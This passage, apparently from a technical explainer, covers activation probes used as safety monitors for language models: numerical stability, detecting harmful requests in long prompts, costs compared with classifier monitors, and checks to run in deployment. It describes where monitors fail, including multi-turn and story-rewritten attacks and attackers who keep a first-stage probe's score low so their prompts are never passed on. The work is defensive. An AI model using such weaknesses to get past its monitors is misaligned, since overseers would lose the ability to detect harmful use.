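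For detection, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe computes the label, as long as the probe works on the texts it will encounter. Computation is rarely a reason to avoid MLP-1, which needs about a million multiplications per activation, compared with roughly 8 billion per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. In Khatri's data, logistic regression was no more stable than MLP-1 under numerical noise. At generated tokens, changing the batch size or number format shifted accuracy by an average of 0.33 points for logistic regression and 0.24 for MLP-1.

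A linear probe is the better default for interpretation. The attention and feed-forward steps in each block begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream's rescaled entries, so a later block could pick up a linearly decodable label the same way the probe does. The probe's weights also give a direction that a researcher can use for steering, whereas an MLP has no single direction to test. An MLP can still be useful as a diagnostic. If it is clearly more accurate than a well-tuned linear probe, that suggests the label combines simpler facts, as it did in Othello.

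## Keeping a probe accurate in deployment

Deployment changes a probe's inputs in two ways. First, the same text gives slightly different activations, because the serving software groups requests into batches of varying size and may use a different number format or GPU from the one that produced the training activations. Second, users send longer texts than the training set contained, write about other subjects and sometimes try to evade the monitor.

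Numerical differences between runs are a much bigger risk for probes on generated tokens than for probes on prompt tokens. Two runs on the same prompt process identical prompt tokens, so a probe on the last one receives almost the same activation both times. The activation at generated token 20 also depends on the tokens the model has already generated, and a tiny numerical difference can change those tokens.

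### Batch size and number format

Khatri tested each probe at batch sizes and in number formats other than those of its training activations. At the prompt, accuracy differed from its value under matched settings by at most 0.47 points across 1,392 comparisons, and it did not change in about three quarters of them. At generated tokens, accuracy changed in 74% of comparisons, by up to 2.35 points.

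He also compared individual verdicts across 174 pairs of runs, using probes on the last block. The middle columns of the table separate texts by whether both runs picked the same tokens at every position he recorded.

| Probed token | Verdicts that flipped, all texts | Same tokens | Different tokens | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
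| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

The unrounded figure at the prompt is 0.076%, or one verdict in about 1,300. At token 20, nearly all the flips come from changed text. The runs picked different tokens for 20.6% of texts, so the two groups contribute

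0.206 × 12.87% + 0.794 × 0.15% = 2.65% + 0.12%

and changed text accounts for about 96% of the total. The true share may be slightly higher, because two runs could have differed briefly between the recorded positions.

### How a rounding error becomes a different sentence

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The GPU programs that multiply matrices and compute attention often split their sums differently for different batch sizes.

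In bf16, changing the batch size moved the prompt activations by about 1% of their length in Llama and Qwen, and by about half that in Gemma. In the two models that could run in fp16, the effect was about one-eighth as large, which is consistent with fp16 having three more bits of precision than bf16 (2³ = 8).

A shift of 1% rarely changes a probe's classification, since most texts lie further than that from the decision boundary. The model's choice of next token is less stable, because the model picks the highest of more than 100,000 scores and the top two are often nearly equal. If "and" scores 12.31 and "but" scores 12.30, rounding can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and all later activations are computed on different text. In Khatri's bf16 runs, changing the batch size flipped 0.14% of probe classifications at the prompt but changed the first generated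 token for 2.1% of texts.

| What changed between runs | Texts with a different token 20 | Verdicts that flipped at token 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 3.6% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 25.1% | 3.63% |
| fp32 to bf16 | 31.7% | 4.37% |

For Llama and Qwen, the last row also includes a change of GPU. Every kind of change that altered any text flipped the verdict on 12.5% to 15.8% of the texts whose tokens differed. The number format therefore mostly affects how often the text changes, and has little effect on whether the verdict flips when it does.

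Using fp32 prevented every flip caused by batch size in this study, but it takes twice the memory of the 16-bit formats. An alternative is batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Khatri recommends it for probes on generated tokens but did not test it. His batches had at most 16 texts, which is small for a commercial service, and larger batches may behave differently.

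Whether a flip is a mistake depends on the label. A review's sentiment is the same in both runs, so if the verdicts differ, one must be wrong. But a monitor for harmful advice might correctly flag one answer to a question and pass another.

### Why accuracy hides flipped verdicts

A probe's accuracy can stay almost the same between two runs even when its verdicts on individual texts change. Suppose a probe classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly in one run. In a second run, it gets 15 of those wrong but corrects 13 of its earlier mistakes. Accuracy falls only from 90.0% to 89.8% because the corrections offset most of the new errors. The flip rate, which is the share of texts whose verdict changed, counts both and is 2.8%.

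Khatri's flips were balanced. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts switched from the first label to the second and 6,813 switched back the other way.

A larger test set makes flipped verdicts even harder to detect from accuracy. If each flip is equally likely to fix or break a verdict, N flips change the number of correct verdicts by about 0.8 × √N on average. With 29 flips among 1,066 sentences, that is about 4 sentences, or 0.4 points. At the same flip rate, a test set ten times as large would have 290 flips but a net change of only about 14 sentences, or 0.13 points, so accuracy would look steadier even though the verdicts were no more stable.

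AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points on average at any position, which Khatri takes as evidence that the probes still ranked the texts well. But AUROC also combines many texts, so changes can cancel out. The correlation between the two runs' scores, 0.96 at token 20, is better evidence, though it still allows for large changes among the fifth of texts whose tokens differed.

### From short prompts to very long ones

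Changes in the inputs can reduce a probe's accuracy far more than rounding does. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the designs only on short prompts. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

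They compared mean and attention probes, which average over the whole prompt, with three designs that take a maximum:

- The moving-average probe uses the mean probe's weights but keeps a running average, in which each new token counts for half, and takes its highest value.
- MultiMax takes the highest token score for each of several heads and adds them up.
- The rolling attention probe computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

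AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, produced another design after trying about 2,500.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
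| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The mean probe fails on long attacks because a few harmful tokens barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands. The attention probe has a similar problem. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have an attention score 5 higher than the rest. Their combined share of the weight is

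10e⁵ / (10e⁵ + T − 10)

which is 60% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.16% in one of 900,000.

Taking a maximum avoids this dilution but gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. If each window independently had a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, a prompt with 1,000 windows would trigger one about 1% of the time, and a prompt with 900,000 windows almost always would. The rolling attention probe is a compromise: averaging over ten tokens smooths out isolated spikes, and text outside the window can't dilute the score.

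Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but Kramár and colleagues report that it made training 22 times as expensive. They present AlphaEvolve's design as a cheaper alternative. Its weights were trained only on short prompts, but the search that produced the design used some long prompts to score candidates. The rolling attention probe is therefore better evidence that a design can generalize from short prompts to long ones.

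The miss rates also depend heavily on the threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks one fifth as much weight in choosing it, the share of long attacks missed rose from 3.0% to 10.0% for rolling attention and from 4.8% to 30.3% for AlphaEvolve's design.

The rolling attention probe handled long prompts, but it still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

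Taking the highest average over a window does not always work best. When McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical or financial decisions, it did worse than averaging or attention over the whole text. They suggest that judging the stakes requires broad context, whereas a request for help with an attack may take up only one sentence of a long prompt.

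### What monitors cost and what they catch

The main alternative to a probe is a separate language model that reads the same text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the two. They also tested a third option, which retrains a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier and reuses the computation of all the earlier layers. They measured how well each method detected prompts seeking information about biological weapons, at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

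| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Detection compared with separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than a model costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between models costing 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About level with a model costing 25% |

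Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, so the costs marked as illustrative are not measurements. Retraining up to 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

A cheap monitor can also decide which texts an expensive one should read:

total cost = cost of first monitor + share passed on × cost of second monitor

If a moving-average probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and passes 5% of prompts to a classifier as large as the main model, the two stages together use 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% as much compute as the main model. Cunningham and colleagues found that using either this probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of detection. However, they tested with prompts that people had written to attack other classifiers. If an attacker learned to keep the probe's score low, their prompts would never be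 passed to the second stage.

McKenzie and colleagues' results also suggest using probes as a first stage of monitoring. Their probes needed about a million times less computation than monitors based on language models. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, the probes detected about 43% of high-stakes conversations, and a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model detected about 55%.

Anthropic's later system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, runs a linear probe on all layers while the model generates its answer. This creates a training problem, because each label describes a whole exchange and most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% on an opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share. The researchers instead averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get z(t), then weighted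 each position's cross-entropy by

weight(t) = softmax over t of z(t)

Positions that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can score the opening low without a large penalty. A confident false alarm gets a high weight and therefore a large penalty.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. It used 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's previous system. People paid to get around it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. This is encouraging but weak evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

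### Checks to run

Several checks would catch most of these problems:

- Run the same texts twice under the batch sizes and number format of the live service, and count the verdicts that flip. Save the generated tokens as well, so that flips caused by changed text can be counted separately from those caused by rounding.
- Report accuracy, missed cases and false alarms for each probed position and each range of input lengths. An overall average can look good while the probe misses nearly every long attack, if long inputs are rare in the test set.
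- Set a separate threshold for each position, using harmless texts from the live service. If a monitor flags a response when any of three positions crosses its threshold, and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the total could be as high as 3%. The thresholds therefore need a joint test. With 10,000 harmless texts, the standard error of a 1% false-alarm rate is about 0.1 points.
- Label some examples from the live service and add them to the training data. For McKenzie and colleagues, 32 such examples raised average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.
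- For audits and disputed verdicts, save the generated text and run it through the model again with the prompt, in one pass with a fixed batch size and number format, before probing it. This re-encoding makes the verdict on a given response repeatable, provided the hardware and software also stay the same. It doesn't stop the model from writing a different response next time, and it needs an extra pass over the whole text, which removes much of a probe's cost advantage in live monitoring.
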